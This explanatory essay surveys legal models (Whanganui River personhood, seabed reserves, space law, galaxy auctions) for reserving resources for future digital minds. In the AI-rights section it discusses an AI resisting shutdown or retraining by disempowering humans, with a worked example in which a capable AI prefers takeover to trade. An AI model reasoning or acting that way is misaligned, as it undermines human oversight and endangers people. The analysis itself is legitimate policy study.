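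The hardest part would be finding people willing to defend the office. The Welsh office has allies partly because its work helps living people. Its list of key achievements in *Cymru Can* includes 27 public bodies that support its recommendation to seek accreditation for paying a living wage, and help for councils that are planning local food supplies. Wildlife groups also share some of its aims, and the bird charity RSPB Cymru celebrated the M4 decision (BBC News, 2019).

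Super-beneficiaries in distant galaxies couldn't offer living voters anything comparable. Their office might do better if it also represented existing digital minds, who could bring complaints, show that the office had helped them and object if politicians tried to close it. But it could end up spending most of its time on those clients, much as the Welsh commissioner spends time on wages and food. The law could reserve part of the budget for beings who don't yet exist, but they would depend on others to notice if the office spent it on something else.

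## Legal personhood for a river and laws against it for AI

The offices in Israel, Hungary and Wales could speak for future generations but owned nothing on their behalf. According to *Reimagining riverine rights* (Choi, 2025), a legal person can own property, make and enforce contracts, and sue and be sued. A legal person doesn't have to be human or alive. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River one. Since then, at least three American states have passed laws to stop AI from becoming a legal person.

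### The river and its two guardians

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gives the name Te Awa Tupua to the whole Whanganui River from the mountains to the sea, including its tributaries, bed and "metaphysical elements". The Act gives Te Awa Tupua all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. An office of two people, called Te Pou Tupua, acts in its name.

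The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one guardian, and the environment minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown (the New Zealand state). Each side must tell the other whom it has in mind and invite comments before they jointly appoint the guardians. The guardians must act in the river's interests. They aren't personally liable for what they do in good faith, and the Auditor-General audits their accounts.

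A group of three advises the river's guardians, and a second group of up to 17 writes a strategy for the river. Its members include representatives of the iwi, councils, conservationists, tourism, farming and the power company Genesis Energy. In Ecuador and Bolivia, by contrast, anyone can sue on behalf of nature, according to Choi. Having a single office of guardians makes it clear who is responsible, but if the guardians are timid, the river's rights may go unused.

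### What the river received

The Crown gave its parts of the riverbed, and its sand and gravel there, to Te Awa Tupua, but kept roads, railways and structures. Nobody may sell, give away or mortgage this land while it is part of the riverbed, though the guardians can grant leases of less than 35 years. The previous authorities still manage the parts in national parks and conservation areas. Private owners can add their stretches of riverbed if the guardians agree.

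The NZ Herald reported that the settlement included NZ$80 million in financial redress, $30 million for a fund to improve the river's health and $1 million to set up the legal framework. About 72% of the money therefore compensated the iwi for past wrongs. The guardians run the river's fund but must distribute the Crown's contribution through competitive grants. They can spend the fund's income and any other donations on their own work. The guardians' funding matters because, as Choi notes, a river's rights are effective only if its representatives have the time, money and expertise to enforce them.

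The Act's most important omission is any right to the river's water. It also creates no rights to fish or plants, and it generally leaves existing private property rights alone. A company that wants to dam the river or take water from it doesn't need the guardians' consent, although the authority that issues permits can treat the guardians as an affected party. Using the riverbed may require their consent. Existing permits remain valid.

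The Revelator reports that power generators have diverted part of the river's upper reaches since the 1970s, seriously reducing the river's ability to flush itself. Whanganui iwi challenged the scheme in court, but the Act didn't end it. If super-beneficiaries received a galaxy on similar terms, they might own it while others kept using its starlight.

When making decisions under some laws, officials must also "recognise and provide for" the river's status, and under others they must have "particular regard" to it. They have to explain in writing how they have done so, but they keep their discretion, so a council could consider the river's interests carefully and still approve a project that harmed it.

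### What has happened since 2017

The first guardians were Dame Tariana Turia, a former member of parliament, and Turama Hawira, an educator. Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017) reported that their term was three years. Turia stepped down in 2021 and Keria Ponga replaced her, according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River* (2021). In Waatea News' *Kaitiaki give voice to Whanganui awa* (2021), Sheena Maru, who chaired the trust that represents Whanganui iwi, said the guardians' role was to make sure that everyone who makes decisions about the river knows its values and considers the voices of its people.

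Other groups have done much of the practical work. *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River* (Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink, 2024) draws on more than 30 interviews to study two examples. One is a project to revive the port at the river's mouth by dredging it, stabilising the banks and expanding a boatbuilding business. A group of local subtribes oversees how the project applies the Act, and staff and contractors attend sessions on the river's values. The project aims to restore the river's abundance, whereas ordinary planning law aims only to avoid, remedy or mitigate harm.

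Their other example was the strategy group, which was still consulting the public on its first draft in 2024, seven years after the Act. Cribb and colleagues conclude that Māori law and the new institutions have mattered more than legal personhood itself.

It is less clear how much the river has benefited. Raffaele Sindoni, a Yale doctoral student, spent five months in Whanganui studying how the Act has worked and is now preparing a book (Te Ao Māori News, *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River’s legal personhood*, 2026). The World Future Council gave the Act its main award in 2025 (Ellis, *Groundbreaking law Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, 2025), but that award honours policies that have influenced legal and political thinking around the world, so it does not show that the water is cleaner.

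Some critics think the Crown made the river its own owner partly to avoid deciding whether the iwi owned it. Reynecke argues in *The Braided River of Legal Personality* that legal personhood reflects the Crown's unwillingness to hand over power, property and sovereignty. Simon (2026) writes in *The limits of legal personhood* that the arrangement will be more than a "bicultural compromise" only if Māori can use it to exercise real authority over their ancestral lands and waters.

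### Generations of campaigning

The iwi had been trying to recover their authority over the river since the nineteenth century. In the Act, the Crown acknowledges that they sent many petitions to Parliament. Some iwi members were convicted after trying to protect their fishing weirs from a trust that was clearing the river for boats. In 1903 Parliament declared that the beds of all navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown.

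From 1938 to 1962, the iwi fought over the riverbed in a series of courts and a royal commission. They had to claim the bed because English law did not recognize a claim to the river as a whole. Several rulings found that they had held the bed in 1840, but the dispute continued. They later opposed the power scheme and took their claims to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown. They signed a settlement in 2014, about 140 years after the government says their struggle began.

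In return, the government got an end to the iwi's historical claims to the river. The settlement also gave the iwi a reason and the means to defend the Act. Parliament could repeal the Act by an ordinary majority, but that would break an agreement with people who had already spent generations in court. Super-beneficiaries who don't yet exist have no such claims to give up in exchange for legal rights.

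Declarations by judges have been less secure. In 2017 an Indian court declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons, but this was overturned, partly because nobody knew who would be liable for damage the rivers caused. In 2019 Bangladesh's High Court gave all the country's rivers legal personhood and made a national commission their guardian. Choi calls the eventual result "only a half success". On appeal, the Supreme Court reduced several of the High Court's orders to suggestions, so the government no longer has to give the commission the legal powers to act for the rivers.

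### American laws against personhood for AI

Idaho's 2022 law, the shortest of the American ones, provides that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". In 2023 North Dakota excluded much the same things from its legal definition of a person, which still includes organisations. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, land, plants, animals, weather or "an astronomical object".

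These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about rights for nature as about AI. A study that Choi cites counted more than 400 legal initiatives on the rights of nature in 39 countries by 2022.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which the Republican representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, is only about AI. As introduced, it would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. They couldn't marry, own property or serve as company directors or managers, and humans would be responsible for any harm the systems caused. Claggett said he wanted to keep humans liable and settle AI's legal status before the technology outpaced the law. Declaring AI systems nonsentient wouldn't change whether they are sentient, but it could stop courts from acting on evidence that they are.

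All four measures would stop a digital mind from owning property in its own name. They would probably also rule out a guardian like the river's, because a guardian exercises someone else's rights and the mind would have none. A company run by humans for the benefit of digital minds would own the assets itself as a legal person, so the minds wouldn't need to be legal persons. None of the four measures clearly prohibits such a company, though probably no court has considered the question yet.

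An ordinary trust is harder to use because it normally needs a beneficiary who can hold the trustees to account, though some kinds of trust don't. With either a trust or a company, the minds couldn't sue if the humans in charge spent the money on something else.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has suggested a way to give an AI more control. Someone sets up an American limited liability company, writes an agreement that commits the company to follow the AI's decisions, and then leaves, so that the company has no human members. The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah might not prevent this, since the legal person is still the company. Ohio's bill is broader and would bar the AI from managing the company. A state's ban has limited reach, though, because a founder could set up the company elsewhere.

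### The case for the bans

One argument for the bans is that companies could use AI persons to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this argument in their 2017 paper *Of, For, and By the People*. Suppose a firm turns its delivery system into a separate legal person with $10,000 in the bank, and the system then causes $10 million of damage. If the victims can sue only the system, they will recover 0.1% of their losses, and the firm will keep its profits. A court also couldn't imprison the system, because it is software.

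Governments already deal with a similar problem in ordinary companies, partly by requiring insurance and by letting courts hold owners responsible in some cases. They could apply the same rules to AI persons. But AI persons might be much cheaper to create and harder to trace. A fraudster who could register a million of them might use each for one contract and then abandon it. A government that isn't confident it could police such fraud has a reasonable case for refusing to allow AI persons.

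The need to keep humans in control is a stronger reason for caution. An AI that could own property could legally buy computing power, hire people and pay for lawyers and lobbyists. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, which is sympathetic to AI rights, warns that giving AIs too many rights too early could make humans more likely to lose control. This concern would remain even if everyone agreed that the AI had experiences.

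The argument that AI doesn't deserve personhood because it isn't conscious is weaker. Choi writes that some legal theorists think anything can be a legal person if the law treats it as able to hold rights and duties, while others think the law should reserve personhood for beings with the moral qualities of humans. Companies qualify only under the first view, and they can own property without being conscious. So a law against AI personhood needs a practical justification, and a conscious AI could deserve protection from cruelty without needing the right to hold money.

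### Public attitudes

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 American adults about AI that could feel pleasure or pain. About a third thought it should have legal personhood or be able to sue in at least some cases. This was the lowest support for any of the nine groups in the survey, which included animals, companies and humans living in the far future.

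The Sentience Institute's survey on AI, morality and sentience, which had 3,500 participants across its 2021 and 2023 rounds, found that in 2023, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported a ban on creating it. These figures add up to 107%, so at least 7% supported both. The two views are consistent, since someone can oppose creating a being and still want the law to protect it if it exists.

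For super-beneficiaries, however, the ban would matter more than the rights, because even excellent legal protection for sentient AI would give them nothing if the country prohibited anyone from making one. Both surveys also asked about hypothetical sentient AI in general, so we can't infer from them whether people would let it own large amounts of property, such as a galaxy.

### Proposals for AI rights

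*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, is one of the most detailed proposals of economic rights for AIs. It argues that advanced AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. The main reason it gives is human safety, so the argument doesn't depend on AIs being conscious.

They start from a situation in which humans and an AI each have reason to strike first. Humans might shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and the AI might try to disempower humans to prevent this. A promise to treat the AI well doesn't solve the problem if the AI can't trust humans to keep it. Enforceable contracts would let the two sides make many small trades, so either side would lose future income by starting a conflict.

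For example, suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 15 and a year of trade at 1. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, trading indefinitely is worth 20, so it prefers peace. If it becomes so capable that humans have little left to offer and a year of trade is worth only 0.5, trading indefinitely is worth 10, so it prefers the takeover. The argument therefore works best for AIs that still need humans, and economic rights could help an AI stop needing them.

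Forethought distinguishes three kinds of rights for AIs. Welfare rights could include a right not to suffer and a right to be switched off on request. Economic rights would let AIs own themselves, so people would have to pay them for their work. Political rights could include the vote, which raises the problem of minds that can copy themselves.

Forethought argues that the first two kinds of rights would improve an AI's situation from its own point of view, and so give it less reason to seize power. Paying AIs might also slow AI development, which could give governments more time to respond. But a country that acted alone would put its companies at a disadvantage, so these rights would probably need an international agreement, and compliance would be very hard to check.

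Forethought doubts that AIs will be able to campaign for such rights the way the Whanganui iwi did. Companies that profit from owning AIs have a reason to train them not to ask for rights. An AI's lack of complaints would then be weak evidence that it had nothing to complain about. But businesses may also want AI agents to have some of the rights companies have, because this would make the agents more useful. AIs could therefore get economic rights for commercial reasons before anyone had settled whether they have welfare.

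Because nobody yet knows which rights are appropriate, Forethought suggests that major new laws should expire unless legislators renew them. It reports that Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. This would also suit bans on AI personhood. Idaho's legislators, for example, could have limited theirs to 20 years and then reviewed the evidence.

Forethought adds that the period could depend on how much computation has taken place rather than on calendar time. That would spare fast digital minds a ban lasting thousands of subjective years, but the law might come up for renewal every few days, which would leave human legislators too little time to consider it.

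### Why personhood gives no share

Legal personhood lets a being hold resources but doesn't provide any. The river Te Awa Tupua became a legal person under one section of the Act and received its land and fund under others. It still has no rights to the water, because the negotiators left those out.

A digital mind with economic rights could try to earn a share, but it might not earn much. Suppose running one mind costs $1,000 a year, and minds are free to copy themselves. As long as they earn more than $1,000, making more copies is profitable, and competition pushes their wages down towards that figure, leaving them almost nothing to buy stars with. Super-beneficiaries might do even worse, because a mind designed to enjoy its life as much as possible may have nothing to sell. If humans had already divided up the galaxies, such minds could own one only as a gift.

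The law also normally gives personhood to something that already exists. Choi stresses that the Act first recognises the river as a living whole and only then makes it a legal person. Even the river's property depends on where it flows, since land the Crown gave it generally goes back to the Crown if the river changes course and leaves that land dry. Super-beneficiaries do not exist yet, so a law that made them all legal persons today would apply to nobody.

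A government could get around this by making the reserve itself a legal person, as New Zealand did with the river, and appointing guardians to keep it for super-beneficiaries. The reserve would exist before any super-beneficiaries did. Or people could set up a company or foundation for the purpose, since the law can create those from nothing. In both cases, somebody with a claim to the galaxies would first have to transfer them, and the guardians or directors would answer to living humans until the first super-beneficiary existed.

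## Seabed areas reserved for countries that cannot yet mine

A reserve needs resources before guardians can look after it. The law of the sea sets aside parts of the deep seabed for countries that can't yet mine. An applicant from a rich country that wants one site for mining nodules has to find two and give one up for those countries.

Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the "common heritage of humankind", an idea that the 1979 Moon Agreement applies to space. No state may claim sovereignty over any of it, and states must share the benefits of mining it fairly. The International Seabed Authority, which has 172 members, decides who may explore or mine there. Most interest is in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Vast numbers lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between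 Hawaii and Mexico.

### How the reserve fills up

The International Seabed Authority (2024) describes the procedure in a policy brief. An applicant from a developed country proposes an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Bangladesh, with enough nodules for two mines. The applicant divides it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and supplies survey data to support the estimate. A commission of experts checks the data and recommends which part the applicant should get. The Authority's Council of 36 member states then decides. The other part goes into a "site bank" open only to developing countries and the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company.

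This is much like sharing a cake by having one child cut and the other choose. The applicant doesn't know which part it will get, so it has a reason to make them equal. The applicant also pays for the surveys of both parts. Because the reserve grows with each claim, nobody has to divide up the whole seabed in advance.

The method works less well when the applicant knows more than the Authority. Suppose the two parts are worth $14 billion and $6 billion. If the Authority chose at random, the reserve would still get half the value on average. But if the applicant's data made the poorer part look slightly richer, the Authority would choose that part for the reserve, which would then get only 30% of the value.

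Nothing in the Authority's brief suggests that anyone has cheated like this, but such cheating would be hard to detect. When the Authority tried to estimate what its reserve contained, it found that surveyors had taken samples 10–15 km apart in some areas and up to 100 km apart in others, and had analysed them in different ways.

Applicants for two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, had trouble finding two sites of equal value, so the Council let them offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead of a second site. Every sulphide applicant and three of the four crust contractors did so. As a result, 10 of the 11 contracts counted in the International Seabed Authority's *Status of Exploration Activities in the Area* (2024) added no sites to the reserve.

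### Who has used it

By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has not authorised anyone to mine. Negotiations over the mining rules will continue into 2027, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), and 46 countries want a pause or moratorium.

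Applicants for nodules have put 1,390,549 square kilometres into the reserve, about two and a half times the area of mainland France. By 2024 seven countries had sponsored contracts for 36% of it:

| Sponsoring country | Year | Area (km²) | Who had given it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | 2011 | 74,830 | Contractors from Germany, Russia and a mainly eastern European group |
| Tonga | 2011 | 74,713 | Germany, Japan, South Korea, France |
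| Kiribati | 2012 | 74,990 | South Korea |
| Singapore | 2015 | 58,280 | United Kingdom |
| Cook Islands | 2016 | 71,937 | Belgium |
| China | 2017 | 72,745 | Russia, the eastern European group, China |
| Jamaica | 2021 | 74,916 | The eastern European group, South Korea, United Kingdom |

Subtracting these areas leaves about 888,000 square kilometres, though the Authority's brief gives 839,218 in one place and 963,119 in another.

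Access to the reserved areas depends on a country's official status as a developing country, so a country can qualify even if it is rich or can already explore the seabed. Singapore qualifies, though it is one of the richest countries per person. China has both given areas to the reserve and taken areas from it, and part of what it took came from another Chinese contractor.

### The company that never started

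The negotiators wanted the Enterprise to mine reserved areas on behalf of humanity. The 1982 convention required member states to fund its first mine. A 1994 agreement, which addressed rich countries' objections, removed that duty and required the Enterprise to begin with joint ventures.

The Enterprise now has an interim director-general, Eden Charles, but still no mining business. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), on the Authority's latest meetings, suggests some reasons. Joint ventures must follow "sound commercial principles", and Russia and India pointed out that nobody has defined these. France thought some steps towards getting the Enterprise running were premature, and Poland questioned an increase in its budget.

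The Enterprise has the right of first refusal on reserved areas, but this right is of little use to a company that can't operate. The 1994 agreement also lets the original contributor apply for a reserved area if the Enterprise hasn't done so within 15 years, as long as the contributor offers the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years start when the area is reserved or when the Enterprise begins to work independently, whichever is later. The Enterprise hasn't begun to work independently, so the 15 years haven't started for any area. If they ran from the date of reservation alone, the oldest areas would have opened to their contributors years ago.

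### Sponsorship and its defenders

A private company needs a member state to sponsor it and take responsibility for supervising it. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). Both are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026). The two companies' areas make up 30% of the reserved seabed that developing countries had taken by 2024. Together they are about twice the area an applicant from a rich country can keep from one application.

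Under the convention, a company that uses a reserved area must be under the "effective control" of a developing country, but the term has no definition. If it means regulatory control, Nauru controls NORI because NORI has to obey Nauru's laws. If it means economic control, NORI's owners in Canada control it. Delegates made some progress in July 2026 by asking who actually controls a company, but they haven't agreed on a definition.

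The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Nauru has about 12,000 people and could never pay for expeditions to a seabed more than four kilometres down, so its right to a reserved area would be worth nothing without a foreign partner. The partnership lets Nauru earn money while the company's investors take the financial risk. Even $2 million a year from the company would come to about $170 per person.

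Nauru, which now uses the name Naoero, can also say that it followed the rules. The Authority approved its sponsorship of NORI in 2011, and in July 2026 the Council extended the contract on the advice of its experts. Nauru's delegates said that decisions about contractors should rest on established rules. They also complained about delay, saying that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one". Five years earlier, Nauru had used a provision meant to make the Council finish the mining regulations within two years.

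This is a good argument that Nauru gained by finding a partner, but not that the partner paid a fair price. A company that wants a reserved area can approach any developing country, so if one government asks for too much, another can offer to sponsor the company for less. This competition could leave most of the value with the company. Countries that sponsor no company would depend on whatever the Authority collects and distributes. In July, Malawi and Uganda asked for a system that would reach these countries, but members haven't agreed on one, and some delegates doubted that mining would bring in much to share.

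### The United States licenses its own miners

The seabed rules were the hardest part of the convention to negotiate, and the International Seabed Authority (2022) says the convention was rejected mainly because disagreements about them were not resolved. The United States never joined. It had already passed its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, in 1980, which lets the government license American companies to mine in international waters without requiring them to give up a second site.

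The act was largely dormant until April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under it. A few weeks earlier, The Metals Company had announced that its American subsidiary would apply.

The American government argues that the convention's seabed rules are a contract that binds only the countries that joined it, and that everyone else keeps the older freedom to use the high seas. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, says that mining without the Authority's permission would violate international law. In *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"*, Van Dyke and Yuen (1982) already saw logical problems in the American position and practical difficulties for companies that mined without the treaty's protection.

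The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, has certified The Metals Company's application to explore. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September 2026, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The Metals Company expects a decision by mid-December on an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). On 4 December another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant, a step towards a licence.

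The government also awarded its first deep-sea exploration leases in November, but those are in American federal waters, where the Authority has no role (Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

Companies have applied for or received American rights to an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half as large as the area the Authority has designated for mining there. Most of the applications came within a year and a half, according to an analysis by the news site Mongabay, published by The Maritime Executive as *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Applications outside the convention overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of the areas reserved for the Enterprise, or roughly 9% of the reserved area that remained in 2024. Charles raised the overlap with the Council in July, and many countries shared his concern,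 but he has no power to stop it.

The Authority has struggled to respond even to companies that hold its own contracts. In January 2026 it asked all 21 contractors whether anything had happened that might put them in breach. All said no, and two called the request unlawful. NORI and TOML then asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international tribunal, to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the chamber ordered the Authority to give them more information about its procedures and told both sides not to make the dispute worse.

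Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract, though many members stressed that this didn't clear the company. Greenpeace objected that the American application by NORI and TOML's sister company used data the two had collected under their contracts with the Authority. If so, access to areas reserved for developing countries has helped a company prepare to mine outside the Authority's system.

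### Adapting the scheme for super-beneficiaries

A similar rule for space could require anyone who claimed a galaxy to set aside another of equal value in a reserve. If people eventually claimed everything within reach, the reserve would hold about 10 billion galaxies. That is half of what super-beneficiaries would get under policy C, but 50 times the 200 million that altruists could buy in the earlier example of moral trade.

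Equal value would be easier to check for galaxies than for seabed areas in one respect, because astronomers can count stars without relying on the claimant's survey, although they would need to know what to count. Developing countries want the same metals as everyone else, so price is a fair measure of what they receive. Price wouldn't be a fair measure for galaxies if humans mostly wanted the nearby ones, as *Stratified Utopia* suggests, and super-beneficiaries could use any. The reserve's guardians should therefore be able to exchange nearby galaxies for a larger number of distant ones.

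The guardians would also need a budget that didn't depend on using the reserve. The Enterprise's long dormancy hurts poor countries that could use the money now, but beings who don't exist yet lose almost nothing while a galaxy sits empty. Their guardians could do a good job for centuries just by refusing to let anyone use the reserve. A deadline like the 15-year rule would be dangerous unless the countdown started only once super-beneficiaries existed and could use their share.

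A reserve for super-beneficiaries could most easily go wrong through leasing. Suppose any government could sponsor a company to use a reserved galaxy on their behalf. The company could create one very happy digital mind, register it as the beneficiary, and use nearly all the galaxy's energy for its own projects. Owning the company wouldn't protect the mind if others made the decisions. A better test than ownership would be how much of the energy went towards super-beneficiaries' welfare, as measured by an independent auditor. Requiring a single office, like the one that acts for the Whanganui River, to approve all leases would stop companies from seeking out the most lenient sponsor.

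None of this would bind a country that stayed out, and the larger the reserve, the more tempting it would be to stay out. Staying out would double what a claimant could keep from the same sites under a rule that reserves half, and multiply it by 10,000 under policy C. The temptation would be greatest for people who want to fill space with their own descendants or followers, while people content with a few galaxies would have little reason to stay out.

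Members of a seabed treaty can put some pressure on outsiders, since a mining company has to sell its metal and may need foreign ships, ports and insurers. Campaigners have asked the Authority to consider blacklisting companies that mine without its permission. But settlers in a distant galaxy would have nothing to sell to Earth and would not need its ports, so a space treaty would have to stop unauthorised ships from leaving. That would require the cooperation of every country able to launch one.

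## Who may claim resources in outer space

Under space law, no country can claim a galaxy. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating any part of outer space, whether they base their claim on sovereignty, use, occupation or anything else. Article I lets all countries explore and use space, provided they do so for the benefit of all countries. More than 110 countries have joined the treaty, including every major space power.

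The Outer Space Treaty bans countries from claiming any part of outer space. It sets no outer boundary, so the ban covers the Andromeda galaxy as well as the Moon. Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. While the ban holds, nobody can lawfully take a galaxy before super-beneficiaries exist or give them one once they do. New Zealand could give the Whanganui River ownership of its bed, with guardians to act for the river, because the Crown owned most of the bed. No government owns a galaxy that it could transfer in the same way.

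The treaty is also easy to leave. Any member can withdraw with one year's notice, and super-beneficiaries might have to wait for centuries.

Lawyers disagree about how much Article II forbids. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay from a left-wing think tank that wants space to remain a commons, describes two disputes. The first is whether the ban covers private owners as well as states. Most lawyers used to think it did, because private property depends on a state to guarantee it. The second is whether someone can own material once they have removed it from where they found it.

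People who think extraction is lawful often compare it to fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. The comparison is reasonable for a small mine on the Moon, but it fails for a civilisation that can use up whole stars. A settler who surrounds a star with solar collectors and owns all the energy leaves nothing for anyone else, and so in practice owns the star.

### Rules written for miners

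Later agreements and laws mostly concern mining within the solar system:

| Agreement or law | Who accepts it | What it implies for other stars |
|---|---|---|
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Fewer than 20 countries | Nothing, because it covers only the solar system |
| American space resources law, 2015 | The United States | Americans may own what they extract, at any distance |
| Artemis Accords, 2020 | Dozens of countries | Nothing directly, because they concern the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids |
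| United Nations draft principles, 2026 | Nobody yet | Little, because they wouldn't be binding |

The Moon Agreement's common-heritage clause commits members to setting up an international system for sharing resources, with special consideration for developing countries, once mining is about to become feasible. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024. Even if every country joined, the agreement would cover only our solar system, and 10²¹ or more stars are within reach.

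The 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell any nonliving resource they obtain in space. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws, which Russia has criticised. The *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025) from the National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement, notes that governments still disagree over whether such laws are compatible with Article II.

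The Artemis Accords are a US-led set of non-binding principles for space exploration. Countries that sign agree that extracting resources isn't in itself appropriation. The accords also allow temporary "safety zones", where others should avoid interfering with an operation. Settlers might use the same idea to keep others away from a star, though a zone that lasted millions of years probably wouldn't count as temporary.

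On 3 November 2026 President Trump issued a proclamation called the American Declaration of Freedom in Space. *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (Smith, 2026) reports that it sets out American hopes for human settlement of "the solar system and beyond". According to *Trump calls for space development on election night* (Novelly, 2026), it calls for American citizens to have a permanent presence in space. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026) reports that it asserts a right to develop and settle the solar system under American law. Settlement doesn't necessarily break the Outer Space Treaty, since Article I lets anyone use space, but it would if the settlers excluded everyone else.

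### Talks at the United Nations

A working group of the United Nations (UN) committee on outer space has been drafting principles on space resources. Its chair, Steven Freeland, published a consolidated draft in September 2026. According to *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026), on 24 September the group held the first of six meetings planned before April 2027. The principles wouldn't be binding, but Ünüvar thinks they could become the foundation of international law on the subject.

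An earlier version, Freeland and Ahmed's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2025), mentioned stewardship of space resources for "both present and future generations". The phrase was in brackets, which mark wording that countries haven't agreed on. Even if countries accept the phrase, most readers will take "generations" to mean humans.

Another bracketed sentence, in a draft preamble from UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, could matter more. It described space resources as "an integral part of outer space". If countries accepted that, opponents of mining could argue that Article II forbids anyone from owning the resources, even after extracting them.

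These talks move slowly because they depend on consensus. In February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries" and proposed "countries in special situations", according to the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space. In June China and several other countries insisted on the old term, and no alternative won general agreement. Given this dispute over terminology, delegates are unlikely to agree soon on a share of resources for minds that don't yet exist.

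### Proposals for dividing the galaxies

Forethought suggests making any claim to resources outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. This would stop others from taking everything before super-beneficiaries exist, though it wouldn't give those beings a share. It would also give their advocates some leverage. If every country had to agree, one sympathetic government could refuse until the others accepted a reserve for super-beneficiaries.

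However, every other government could make demands too. If 193 countries each had an independent 99% chance of accepting a deal, all of them would accept it only about 14% of the time. Requiring only a large majority would make agreement easier, but a single government could then no longer insist on a reserve. Under either rule, a country able to launch ships could ignore the reserve unless others stopped it.

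*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, covers how resources in space would be divided, including through auctions of galaxies. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligent AI until 2040, and it is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved the auctions out of the main text because they might put off policymakers in Washington. The auctions are now in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance.

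In the scenario, everyone gets tickets they can sell, worth on average about a ten-billionth of the accessible universe, or two galaxies. The supplement also discusses making people wait before they can sell, and distributing resources gradually, with 10% given out at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. Another idea is to give 10% to people who have behaved altruistically.

People would receive the tickets and could use their galaxies to create super-beneficiaries, but none of these features reserves a share for such beings. The altruists' 10% would be 2 billion galaxies, ten times what altruists could buy in the earlier example of moral trade, though they might prefer to use them for other causes. Gradual distribution could help super-beneficiaries directly if they existed in time for a later round and were eligible.

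The scenario also bans slavery and torture everywhere, which would protect any digital minds that people did create. But the ban depends on knowing which minds can suffer. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum post that announced the scenario, says that, according to the supplement, advanced AI might have to work out the details.

Another commenter objected to giving religious fundamentalists and other fanatics large parts of the universe. A defender of the plan replied that dogmatic settlers were unlikely to keep their exact beliefs for more than a few hundred years, or a couple of thousand at most, and that agreements to tolerate one another have worked better than religious wars. The objector's side countered with the good point that believers could ask an AI to keep them faithful. If many did, the groups that Dickens expects to crowd out the Welfareans might never lose interest in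 their galaxies.

### A critic of permanent inequality

A critic of the scenario argued in July 2026 that free trade in galaxies would make today's inequality permanent. After AI has ended ordinary scarcity, the main benefit of more resources may be a longer life. Someone with 1,000 galaxies has about 1,000 times as much usable energy as someone with one, and could live roughly 1,000 times as long. The critic compared the tickets to the vouchers that Russians received for state companies in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs cheaply, and a few owners soon controlled the companies.

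The critic's first remedy is to make each person's share inalienable, so that nobody could sell, mortgage or lease it. This would protect people from selling too cheaply, but it would also prevent moral trade. The altruists in the earlier example would have only their original 20 million galaxies instead of 200 million. People with no use for a distant galaxy couldn't give it to a super-beneficiary either, since a gift is also a transfer.

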